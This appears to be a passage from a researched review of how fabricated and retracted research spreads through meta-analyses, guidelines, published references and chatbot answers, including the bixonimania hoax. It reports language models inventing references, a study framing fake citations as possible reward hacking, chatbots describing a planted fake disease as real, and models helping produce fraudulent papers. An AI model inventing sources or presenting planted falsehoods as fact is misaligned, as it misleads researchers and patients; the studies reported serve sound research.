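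A third example is more closely tied to a recommendation. A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility advised against offering aromatase inhibitors alone, because they had no benefit over an older drug, clomiphene. One review it used had pooled four trials of the aromatase inhibitor letrozole and found no significant difference in the number of dominant follicles, the ones most likely to release an egg. Without the one retracted trial, letrozole produced slightly more, with a difference of 0.20 (interval 0.17 to 0.23). Including the retracted trial had therefore masked a difference, the opposite of the effect of the invented lorvanil trial. But a fifth of a follicle may not make infertile couples much more likely to have a baby, so the panel might well have given the same advice.

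Large changes in a review's results may also never reach a guideline. Removing two retracted trials from a meta-analysis of blood-pressure drugs and walking distance changed the result from a large but uncertain gain to a significant loss, but Xu and colleagues found no guideline that had used that meta-analysis. Their count of 157 documents therefore shows where distorted evidence was available to guideline panels, but not how many recommendations would have been different without it.

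### Does one retracted trial affect three reviews?

Xu and colleagues report that, on average, one retracted trial affects about three reviews and each affected review affects about three guidelines. The first average leaves out most of the trials, and the second leaves out most of the reviews.

Dividing the 847 reviews by the 312 retracted trials that at least one of them had pooled gives 2.7 reviews per trial. The other 1,018 retracted trials did not appear in any of these reviews. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.64, which is the better starting point for estimating how far a newly fabricated trial would spread. Both figures are somewhat low because a review that pooled several retracted trials is counted only once.

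The second average is closer to two than three, since 157 documents divided by 68 reviews is 2.3. It could be higher if many of the documents used several of the reviews. More importantly, it applies only to the 8% of reviews with the most serious changes. VITALITY found one guideline document for every eight or nine retracted trials, whereas He, Zhai and Zhang combine the two averages to conclude that one retracted trial could reach nine guidelines.

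The real number is probably higher. The search covered only documents in English and left out guidelines that used the trials directly or relied on the other 779 reviews. The study also excluded network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once. But including all of these would be unlikely to raise the average close to nine.

### How long retraction takes

The median time to retraction for trials in VITALITY was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials took about seven and a half years or more. Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026) examined the same 1,330 trials in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* and found that six researchers with exceptionally many retractions had co-authored 290 of them (22%). The median time to retraction was 14 years for those trials, compared with about 16 months for the rest.

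Some of this delay came after other researchers had noticed problems. Lyu and colleagues report that letters to journals raised concerns about one of the six, the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato, almost ten years before his first retractions. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the median time from a complaint to a journal's first correction is 22.1 months.

These figures probably understate how long flawed trials go unretracted, because VITALITY included only trials that journals had retracted by November 2024. If a journal takes ten years to retract a fabricated trial published in 2022, the median doesn't include that delay.

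Slow retraction also limits what a careful reviewer can do. Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Checking a retraction database just before publication could have caught the retracted trials, except where the notice came out while the review was in press. The other 61.7% appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so the check would have found nothing. In the leading journals that Graña Possamai and colleagues studied, 74% of reviews appeared before the retractions.

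Reviewers often miss retractions that they could have found. Fanelli and colleagues looked at meta-analyses published at least a year after the retraction of a study they cited. In 61 of these, the reviewers had considered pooling the study and had no reason to exclude it other than the retraction. They excluded it for that reason in 21 and included it, or appeared to, in the other 40. Like other citation counts, this one leaves out reviewers who dropped a retracted study without citing it.

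Reviews seldom change after publication. In *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) found 77 reviews and guidelines that used already-retracted trials as evidence without any caution. Half were published more than two years after the retraction, and none had been corrected by October 2021. Results had been corrected in 6 of the 130 reviews and 2 of the 18 guidelines published before the retraction. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues have tested whether alerting authors and editors helps.

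### Flawed trials that no journal has retracted

Several responses in The BMJ argue that VITALITY covers only a small part of the problem, because journals never retract most untrustworthy trials. One response describes 172 trials from a single research group. In July 2019, its authors reported serious concerns about all of them to the journals and publishers, including evidence that random allocation could not have produced the treatment groups described. More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of the 157 trials listed in the Web of Science. Systematic reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times. About 87% of the citations were to trials that a retraction check would not have flagged.

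Estimates of how many trials are untrustworthy depend on the threshold used. Another response cites estimates that 25–40% of randomised trials are not trustworthy enough to include in a review. Lyu and colleagues cite an assessment of 95 trials in Cochrane reviews, which are widely regarded as among the most rigorous. It found some concerns about 24 of the trials and serious concerns about six. Only two of these had been retracted or carried an expression of concern. The six serious cases make up about 6% of the trials assessed, which is far below 25–40% but three times as many as journals had flagged.

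VITALITY's totals are therefore almost certainly too low for flawed trials as a whole, but its rates of change may not apply to the unretracted ones. Investigators tend to examine everything a suspected author has published, so the retracted trials include many by a few prolific researchers on the same topics. Together, those trials can dominate a meta-analysis, as they may have in the comparison of droperidol and granisetron, where 16 of the 19 trials had been retracted. A single fabricated trial among many genuine ones would usually have less influence.

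## Audits of published papers for references to works that do not exist

Nonexistent references have become much more common in published papers since 2023, though they can't enter a meta-analysis the way fabricated trials can. Two large audits both found this rise, but their rates differ more than thirtyfold, probably because one checked only references with a PubMed number, which an invented article usually lacks. By late 2026, the best language models rarely invented references in some tests, but nobody has yet shown that fewer are being published.

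### How often current models invent references

How often language models cite works that do not exist depends heavily on the task. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web search by asking them to supply in full a reference removed from each of 69 passages of published biomedical text. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper the researchers could not find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35%.

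Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. It invented 21% of the references it did supply. Every developer's smallest model was worse at naming real papers than its larger ones, and Mistral's Ministral 3B invented 98% of its references.

This test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was a fabrication that the researchers had already found in print, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence well. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) set a similar task with 63,944 gaps in published text, and reports that 70.5% of the references from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched a record in a large database. Of 100 unmatched titles that were checked, 79 were wrong or invented, which implies that about a fifth of all the model's references had a title that belongs to no real work.

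Models invent far fewer references when they can choose familiar sources. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law. Two of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited from memory. Statutes are few and often cited, so they are easier to remember than obscure medical papers. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no citations or almost none. Several small models with the same tool still invented up to 24% of their citations because they seldom or never used it.

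Giving a model a reading list also reduces invented citations. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten papers from a list, and none invented more than 1.2% of its citations in the first round. The rate was similar, at 0.7%, for Jeong's research agents, which could search biomedical databases.

Asking for sources can increase fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and computing-related science to 12 versions of open models. Some had been trained only to predict text, while others had been trained further to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication among the assistants but not among the text predictors, a difference of 48 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

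Naboulsi suspected that training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, whether or not the sources existed. But the assistants may instead have been following an instruction to provide references, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones.

### How Zhao and colleagues counted

These tests show what a model writes on request. Zhao and colleagues instead studied the references that remained in papers after authors, moderators and editors had had a chance to remove false ones. They collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025.

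The papers came from PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of full-text biomedical articles, and three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review. Of the three, arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

The researchers first looked up every title in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free database, and matched 95.1% of references. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles the software had misread. A language model removed entries that didn't look like academic references, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaner titles reduced it to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

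Some real works still went unmatched, as they had before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models became popular as a baseline for ordinary errors, and attributed the later excess to language models. They did not label individual references as invented. If 0.5% of references went unmatched in a typical month of 2022 and 0.8% in a month of 2025, the estimate for the later month would be 0.3%, but nobody could tell which three of every eight unmatched references were invented.

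| Collection | Papers | Average references per paper | Estimated nonexistent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 30 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 81 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 64 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (10% sample) | 374,807 | 51 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimated that 146,932 nonexistent references entered these collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The figure is less precise than it looks because almost two thirds of the August total came from PMC, and the researchers must have scaled that part up from their one-in-ten sample.

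The SSRN number is also surprisingly small. At a rate of 1.91%, 767 nonexistent references correspond to only about 40,000 references in the month. That is roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average, assuming its papers cover the same years as the others. Some records may have been missing, in which case the true total for 2025 would be higher.

### Many papers with a few invented references

Zhao and colleagues found that the excess was spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few with largely invented reference lists. In PMC, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. They suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a model and check only some of them.

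This describes the biomedical papers better than SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 points. If those papers have reference lists of average length, they add unmatched references equal to at least 1% of all SSRN references, which is more than half of SSRN's excess. A small group of badly affected papers may therefore account for much of the total on SSRN. The same calculation for PMC gives about 3% of the excess.

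Papers with unmatched references also tended to come from small teams and less experienced researchers. Their last authors had published fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PMC. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in papers published per year. Their work may attract fewer readers than that of established researchers, which would limit how often others copy its references, but the audit did not measure this.

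### What gets past moderators and reviewers

Volunteer moderators and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and estimated that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts did not exist, several times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references in submissions still appeared on the site.

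The 78.8% figure is a poor measure of how well people can spot an invented reference. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. Much of the screening effect may come from careless authors making several kinds of mistakes in the same manuscript.

Journals also published most of these references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. If this figure covers every unmatched reference, it overstates how many invented ones survive, because some are real works missing from the databases, and authors have no reason to remove those. For example, if half of the unmatched references were real and 95% of the real ones survived, about 76% of the invented ones would have survived.

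Higher-impact journals were only partly protected from nonexistent references. Rates were lowest in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth. Between these groups, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% and did not fall steadily as impact rose.

### Citation-only entries and the references that escape the count

Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar's citation-only entries for works they could not trace to a real publication had increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Such an entry shows that at least one indexed paper lists the work, but not whether later authors copied the reference or found the entry and trusted it.

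These entries also make the audit less complete, because it accepted titles that several papers cited consistently. If ten papers each cite a different invented article on lorvanil, the imaginary sleep drug, the audit can count all ten, but it may count none if they all cite the same invented article by Halvorsen and Ito. The estimate for 2025 therefore leaves out the nonexistent references that authors have copied most, which matter most for how far a falsehood spreads.

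Audits will probably miss more references to nonexistent works as papers age. Such a reference would fail the Google Scholar check in 2025 if no other paper had cited it, but it might pass in 2028 because other papers had copied it in the meantime. The literature of 2025 would then look cleaner in the later audit than in the first.

An invented reference could also appear in several papers because their authors each got it from the same model. Topaz and colleagues provide some evidence against this. For the 50 passages with a known fabrication, the models usually invented a new reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the original fabrications, and 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. Identical inventions are therefore more likely to come from copying than one might expect. However, the researchers did not know which model had written each original,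 and a model may repeat its own inventions more often than it matches those of other models.

The audit also misses references that combine a real title with false details. Topaz and colleagues found that the models got the author list right in 52% of the references that had a real title and a working identifier. The wrong lists typically had a correct first author and invented co-authors.

Other cases are harder to classify. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint the researcher Guillaume Cabanac had posted in 2021. But the citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Whether an audit counts the cited work as nonexistent depends on how closely it requires titles to match.

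### Why a second large audit found so many fewer

In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published another audit in The Lancet. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references, according to Badalova and Mayr. In one of the papers, on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected 98.4% of the affected papers.

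About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. This rose to one in 458 in 2025, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024.

The two audits differ greatly on the rate per reference, even though both examined papers in PMC. As Tay explains, the Lancet researchers tried to verify 97.1 million references with PubMed numbers, so the 4,046 fabrications come to 0.004%. That average includes earlier years, when fabrications were rarer. In 2025, one paper in 458 had fabricated references. If those papers had the average of 1.44 each, the rate was about 0.008%, which is 33 times lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August.

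| | Zhao and colleagues (PMC) | Lancet audit |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | 19.2 million from a one-in-ten sample | 97.1 million with PubMed numbers |
| What counts | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | Individual references judged to be fabricated |
| Rate per reference in 2025 | 0.27% (August) | About 0.008% |
| Papers for each nonexistent reference in 2025 | About 7 | About 320 |

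The PubMed numbers probably explain most of the difference. A nonexistent article has no PubMed number, so a reference to it would normally lack one and could be included in the Lancet count only if it carried another paper's number. Topaz and colleagues describe the fabrications they flagged as plausible titles and authors attached to the identifiers of unrelated papers.

The other 28.5 million references (23%) had no PubMed number to check. For both audits to be right about 2025, about 1.2% of these would have to cite works that do not exist. This is possible, though the unchecked references also include many books, reports and websites.

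The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The Lancet researchers used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as abbreviated titles, and may have dismissed some real fabrications, so their figure is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would include any increase in unmatched references that language models did not cause, so the true rate in PMC could be somewhat below 0.27%.

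### Audits of conferences and surveys

Smaller audits can check each suspected reference by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one nonexistent reference in nearly 300 papers, most from 2025. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, including more than 100 in the main proceedings or its companion volume, Findings. EMNLP 2025 was the most recent of the conferences, which suggests a rapid rise, but comparisons also need to account for the conferences' different sizes.

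GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. AI Frontier's *100 Fake Citations Passed NeurIPS Peer Review* (2026) reports that the scan found over 100 invented citations in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned. If the papers averaged 30 references each, as arXiv papers do, about 0.07% of their references would be invented. GPTZero's count includes entries that paired a real identifier with the wrong paper, and the company has a commercial interest in finding problems.

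A failed search is weak evidence that a work does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 904 references that appeared to cite computing education venues but had not matched a publisher's records. A second database had no title match for 239 of them. The paper still counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

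*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported in its first version that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language model research were fabricated. When the researchers checked the surveys' source files, the share fell to about 0.14%, with most of the fabricated references in a few surveys. Nearly all of the original 17% came from mistakes in extracting and classifying citations.

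Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this problem, since errors that occurred at the same rate before 2023 cancel out. But their estimate of 0.39% for arXiv is still about three times the corrected survey rate, and further above the rough NeurIPS rate. People who write surveys and accepted conference papers may be more careful than arXiv authors in general, and auditors who must confirm every case will miss some. The comparison suggests that the arXiv estimate is the right order of magnitude but may be somewhat high. It gives little support to a rate as low as the Lancet one, although the Lancet rate comes from a different field.

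### Other possible causes of the increase

The excess over the baseline could have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Databases take time to index new work, and recent papers cite more recent work than older papers do. A search soon after the last papers appeared would therefore fail more often for those papers, even if every reference were real. Subtracting a baseline from before 2023 doesn't correct for this, because the databases had years to index the older references before the search. The final Google Scholar search should have found many of the missing works, but probably not all.

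Citation habits may also have changed. Researchers who write about AI often cite software, company reports and blog posts, which academic databases cover poorly. The language model used to filter out non-academic references would have removed some of these. Any it missed would have inflated the estimate most in computer science, one of the fields where Zhao and colleagues found high rates.

Given the Lancet results, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole increase. A missing database record cannot easily give a real reference the PubMed number of an unrelated paper, yet the share of papers with such fabrications rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The two audits also found the sharpest rise at the same time, although they used different methods.

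Nonexistent references were also more common in arXiv subfields with higher estimated use of language models in abstracts (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers. The correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained, some of which could reflect differences in how thoroughly databases cover each subfield.

Paper mills could have contributed too. If most of their papers had largely invented reference lists, they would account for little of the increase in PMC, where such papers remained rare. But a mill that used a language model might well produce papers with only one or two invented references. The audits can't distinguish these papers from those by honest but careless authors.

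The timing is harder to explain. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and spread quickly as a writing aid in 2023, but nonexistent references increased fastest from mid-2024. Slow publication could explain the delay in journals, but not on arXiv, where preprints appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically. But in tests, search tools nearly eliminate nonexistent references. Such tools may still have encouraged many more authors to ask AI for references, including authors whose models did not search.

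### Is the problem fading?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou argued that many well-known weaknesses of language models had disappeared. They retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references.

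*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on this work, described the leading models as at or approaching zero. Later that month, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

Queen and Zou classified the finding about references as expired. In their scheme, a finding expires when the estimated effect falls to a fifth of its original size. A fifth of 55% is 11%, which would still be a serious problem for anyone who used the references unchecked. A finding can also expire while some individual models still show a strong effect.

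The literature reviews also let a model cite works it knew well. An author who wants a source for a sentence already written is giving the model a task closer to the test by Topaz and colleagues, in which models released in 2026 invented 35% of references. The newest of those models came out in May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The tested models also had no web search, which Tay notes most modern systems have.

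The share of published references that do not exist can rise even as language models invent references less often, if authors take more of their references from models. Suppose that in 2023 authors took 0.2% of their references from models without checking them, and half of those did not exist. Nonexistent references would then make up 0.1% of the total. If authors took 5% of their references from models in 2025, also unchecked, and 8% of those did not exist, the share would quadruple to 0.4%.

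If authors took every reference from a model that invented 0.2% of them, as the two leading models did on Thai law, at most 0.2% of published references would not exist. That is lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimates for all four collections in August 2025. At 0.7%, the rate for Jeong's agents, the maximum would exceed the estimates for every collection except SSRN. So whether the problem fades depends partly on which models authors use and whether those models search.

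The audits are too old to settle the question. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, but their data on published papers end in 2025. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026, when the rate was still rising. Neither includes papers written with the models that Queen and Zou found to be much better.

If newer models reduce the rate of nonexistent references, the drop will probably appear in arXiv preprints before it appears in PMC, because a journal article published in late 2026 may date from a draft written a year earlier with an older model. The drop should be largest in fields where authors use models with search. A new audit would need to account for citation-only entries, because a growing number of them could make the rate appear to fall even if models invented as many references as before.

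## Known fabrications followed into journals, search engines and chatbots

Audits count nonexistent references but seldom show where each one came from or who relied on it later. In a few cases, the falsehood's origin is known, so its spread can be traced. In the best documented case, researchers made up an eye condition, posted papers about it, and found that chatbots and a medical journal treated it as real. Other cases began with a joke, a garbled phrase, or references that a chatbot probably invented.

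### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she needed a case she could trace. In March 2024, her team began publishing blog posts about bixonimania, a made-up discolouration of the eyelids that they blamed on blue light from screens. The name should have raised suspicion, since doctors use the ending "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions.

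Chatbots gave their first known answers about bixonimania within weeks. According to Thorpe's *AI Hoax Disease Bixonimania Exposes Cracks in European Academic Integrity*, on 13 April Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, while Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor. Tangermann writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that chatbots began giving such answers after the team uploaded two fake papers, but neither was online by 13 April. If Thorpe's date is right, the chatbots relied on the blog posts or on details in the question.

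The preprint server Preprints.org approved the first paper ten days after receiving it and posted it on 26 April. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, reports that software could detect the condition with 92% accuracy and that it affects about 1 in 90,000 people.

A day later, Heilig reports in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, the AI search engine Perplexity was already describing how common the disease was. La Nación (2026) gives Perplexity's figure as one in 90,000. Like a repeated misprint in a reference, this number can be traced to its source, because Perplexity is very unlikely to have produced it independently. A model could not have learned it in training, which takes much longer than a day, so Perplexity almost certainly found the preprint through a web search.

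The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light turned people's eyelids pinker. Its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", and it lists "fifty made-up individuals" as participants. The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, supposedly paid for the trial in recognition of its "advanced trickery". The fabricated study also cites nonexistent papers. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease.

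Anyone who read either preprint in full should have noticed the joke. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that at least one of them stated that the entire paper was made up. The abstracts are less obviously absurd. The first contains no joke, although it gives the wavelengths of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A person or program that read only the abstracts could have missed most of the warnings.

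### How patients could have encountered it

Some of the published answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about symptoms. A question that names a disease implies that the disease exists, but a patient is more likely to describe pink eyelids and ask what could be wrong.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that bixonimania was never the first suggestion when she did this. The chatbot started with conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, it went through other conditions before suggesting bixonimania. A patient could have had the same conversation, but she knew which details would lead to bixonimania.

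### One sentence in a medical journal

In November 2024, the journal Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The patients with the darkest circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day looking at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with the mildest. In discussing this result, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cites one of the preprints.

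The second preprint's abstract says that researchers have hypothesised a link with blue light, while the Cureus paper states the link as fact. This is a small example of the transmutation that Greenberg found in research on muscle disease. The sentence in the Cureus paper added nothing to the study's data, but it supported the paper's existing argument about screens. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers who cite such work let AI tools gather references for them. That would explain the citation, but so would a hurried search by hand.

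She also believes that chatbots described the disease as real more confidently because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared chatbot answers from before and after the Cureus paper came out.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it, when a journalist from Nature asked about the citation. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the paper contained three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. Their measurements of 250 patients did not depend on the preprint, so the editors must have taken the reference as a sign of wider carelessness. Readers who relied on the measurements still don't know whether anything is wrong with them.

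### The answers in 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT described the condition bixonimania as probably made up or pseudoscientific, but a few days later it described it as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

Nature published its account on 7 April 2026, and Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint three days later. Its notice for *Bixonimania* cited fabricated content. Several chatbots then reportedly began to give correct answers. By then, a web search for the name would have returned news stories about the hoax, so a chatbot could answer correctly without identifying the original papers as fake.

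Retellings also exaggerated the hoax. According to a viral claim, ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. aicentral's newsletter post *Bixonimania* traces this claim to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. The same post states that the Cureus paper went unretracted for nearly two years. The headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, claims that ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people, but the article gives no evidence.

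### What one planted disease can show

The experiment shows that an invented disease can get from a blog into chatbot answers and from a preprint into a medical journal, but not how often this happens. The published accounts quote a handful of chatbot answers without giving the number of questions asked, and ChatGPT's reversal in March 2026 shows how misleading a single answer can be.

The Gothenburg experiment also had nothing to compare bixonimania with. A stronger test might use thirty invented diseases. Researchers would write blog posts about ten of them, preprints about another ten and nothing about the rest, then ask chatbots the same questions about all thirty with web search on and off. The answers about the last ten would show how often a chatbot treats a disease as real just because a user names it. Comparing the answers with search on and off would separate what a model finds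 online from what it learned during training, which the Gothenburg experiment could not do.

The hoaxers' test was also easy to pass because "bixonimania" was a new word. In April 2024, a search for it would have found little besides the team's own writing. If they had made a false claim about conjunctivitis instead, a search would also have found thousands of genuine papers.

Controlled studies offer better evidence on whether a scholarly appearance misleads language models. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. On average, adding either kind of citation increased errors, and every model did worst when a true claim came with a fabricated citation. In some comparisons, however, fabricated citations reduced errors in three of the models by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes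 another study, in which 20 models were more likely to elaborate on false medical information when it looked like a clinical document than when it looked like a social media post. The preprints' format may therefore have helped mislead chatbots, although the blog posts alone seem to have been enough to mislead Copilot and Gemini.

### Objections to planting it

People who asked a chatbot about sore eyes in 2024 had not agreed to receive a fake diagnosis, unlike patients in a medical challenge trial, who agree to let researchers infect them. Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible, and a mild eyelid condition was a sensible choice. Even so, someone could have worried about it, paid for an appointment or overlooked the real cause of their symptoms.

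The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, acknowledges that the researchers designed the experiment to be low risk but classifies the outcome as a clear harm. Neither the entry nor the public accounts identify anyone who was hurt. This is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, because there is no record of who received the chatbots' answers.

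Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. By July 2024 the team had striking answers from four chatbots, and the second preprint stayed up for another 21 months. Leaving it up made the Cureus citation possible, which is probably the experiment's most informative result, but three researchers lost a publication because of it. A fixed date for withdrawing the preprints and a public explanation would have limited the risk but not removed it, because authors sometimes continue to cite hoax papers even after a retraction, as *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox* observes.

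### A joke that became a patient

Another imaginary condition, "Tin Man syndrome", came from a 2015 April Fools' article that described a person's heart sitting in the abdomen. Ten years later, the journal Medicine published a case report of a healthy man with this anatomy. Retraction Watch (2025) reported on 15 August that research-integrity sleuths believed the images came from the joke article. The journal retracted the case report a week later, along with five others that shared authors with it. According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, the author later admitted that the report was fake.

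Here somebody invented a patient with an invented disease. This is potentially worse than citing such a disease, as the Cureus paper did, because a later review of rare heart conditions could count the patient as a case. None of the six papers had any Web of Science citations when the journal retracted them. Medicine had published all six that year, so other authors had had little time to cite them.

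### AI-written papers in Google Scholar

An AI-written paper is easiest to find when its author forgets to delete the chatbot's own remarks. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update", which ChatGPT often used at the time. Some of the papers they found quoted the phrases legitimately or disclosed their use of AI, but the other 139 showed signs of undisclosed use.

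Of those 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. About 57% dealt with health, the environment or computing. Google Scholar listed them all among ordinary research, and copies had spread to other archives and social networks, where a retraction might never reach them. Haider and colleagues worried that somebody could deliberately fill search results with plausible papers on a disputed subject.

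The search shows that such papers reach the index, but not how common they are or whether their findings are false. A researcher may have used ChatGPT only to polish the introduction to a real experiment. The search also misses papers whose authors deleted the telltale phrase. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used a broader signal, the sudden rise of words that language models overuse, and estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with such a model. Most of those papers presumably report real work, so signs of AI writing are poor evidence of fabrication.

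Strzelecki (2025) found similar leftover phrases in papers from well-ranked journals too, and other researchers had already cited many of those papers.

How easily someone can produce a fraudulent paper depends partly on the model they use. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) describes a test of how readily language models help with academic fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 produced content that a user could submit fraudulently in about 1% of cases, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. Because a fraudster can choose the more compliant model, the average across models matters less than the worst one that is easy to use.

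### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" describes no real technique, but it appears in about two dozen papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced one likely origin to articles from the 1950s in Bacteriological Reviews. Software that converted the scanned pages into text apparently read across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the next.

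The phrase may also have come from mistranslation. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Several of the papers have Iranian authors, and some of those papers predate ChatGPT. Both explanations could be true, since a scanning error could have put the phrase into digital archives while mistranslation put it into new papers.

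Snoswell and colleagues then had language models continue passages from the original articles to test whether they had learned the nonsense phrase. GPT-3 consistently produced it, whereas the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers suspect that the models learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to confirm this.

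This test is biased towards producing the error, because a model that has memorised the badly scanned article will reproduce its next words. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot would insert the phrase into a new manuscript. Authors can also copy the phrase from one another or introduce it through mistranslation, so its appearance in a recent paper doesn't prove that a language model wrote it.

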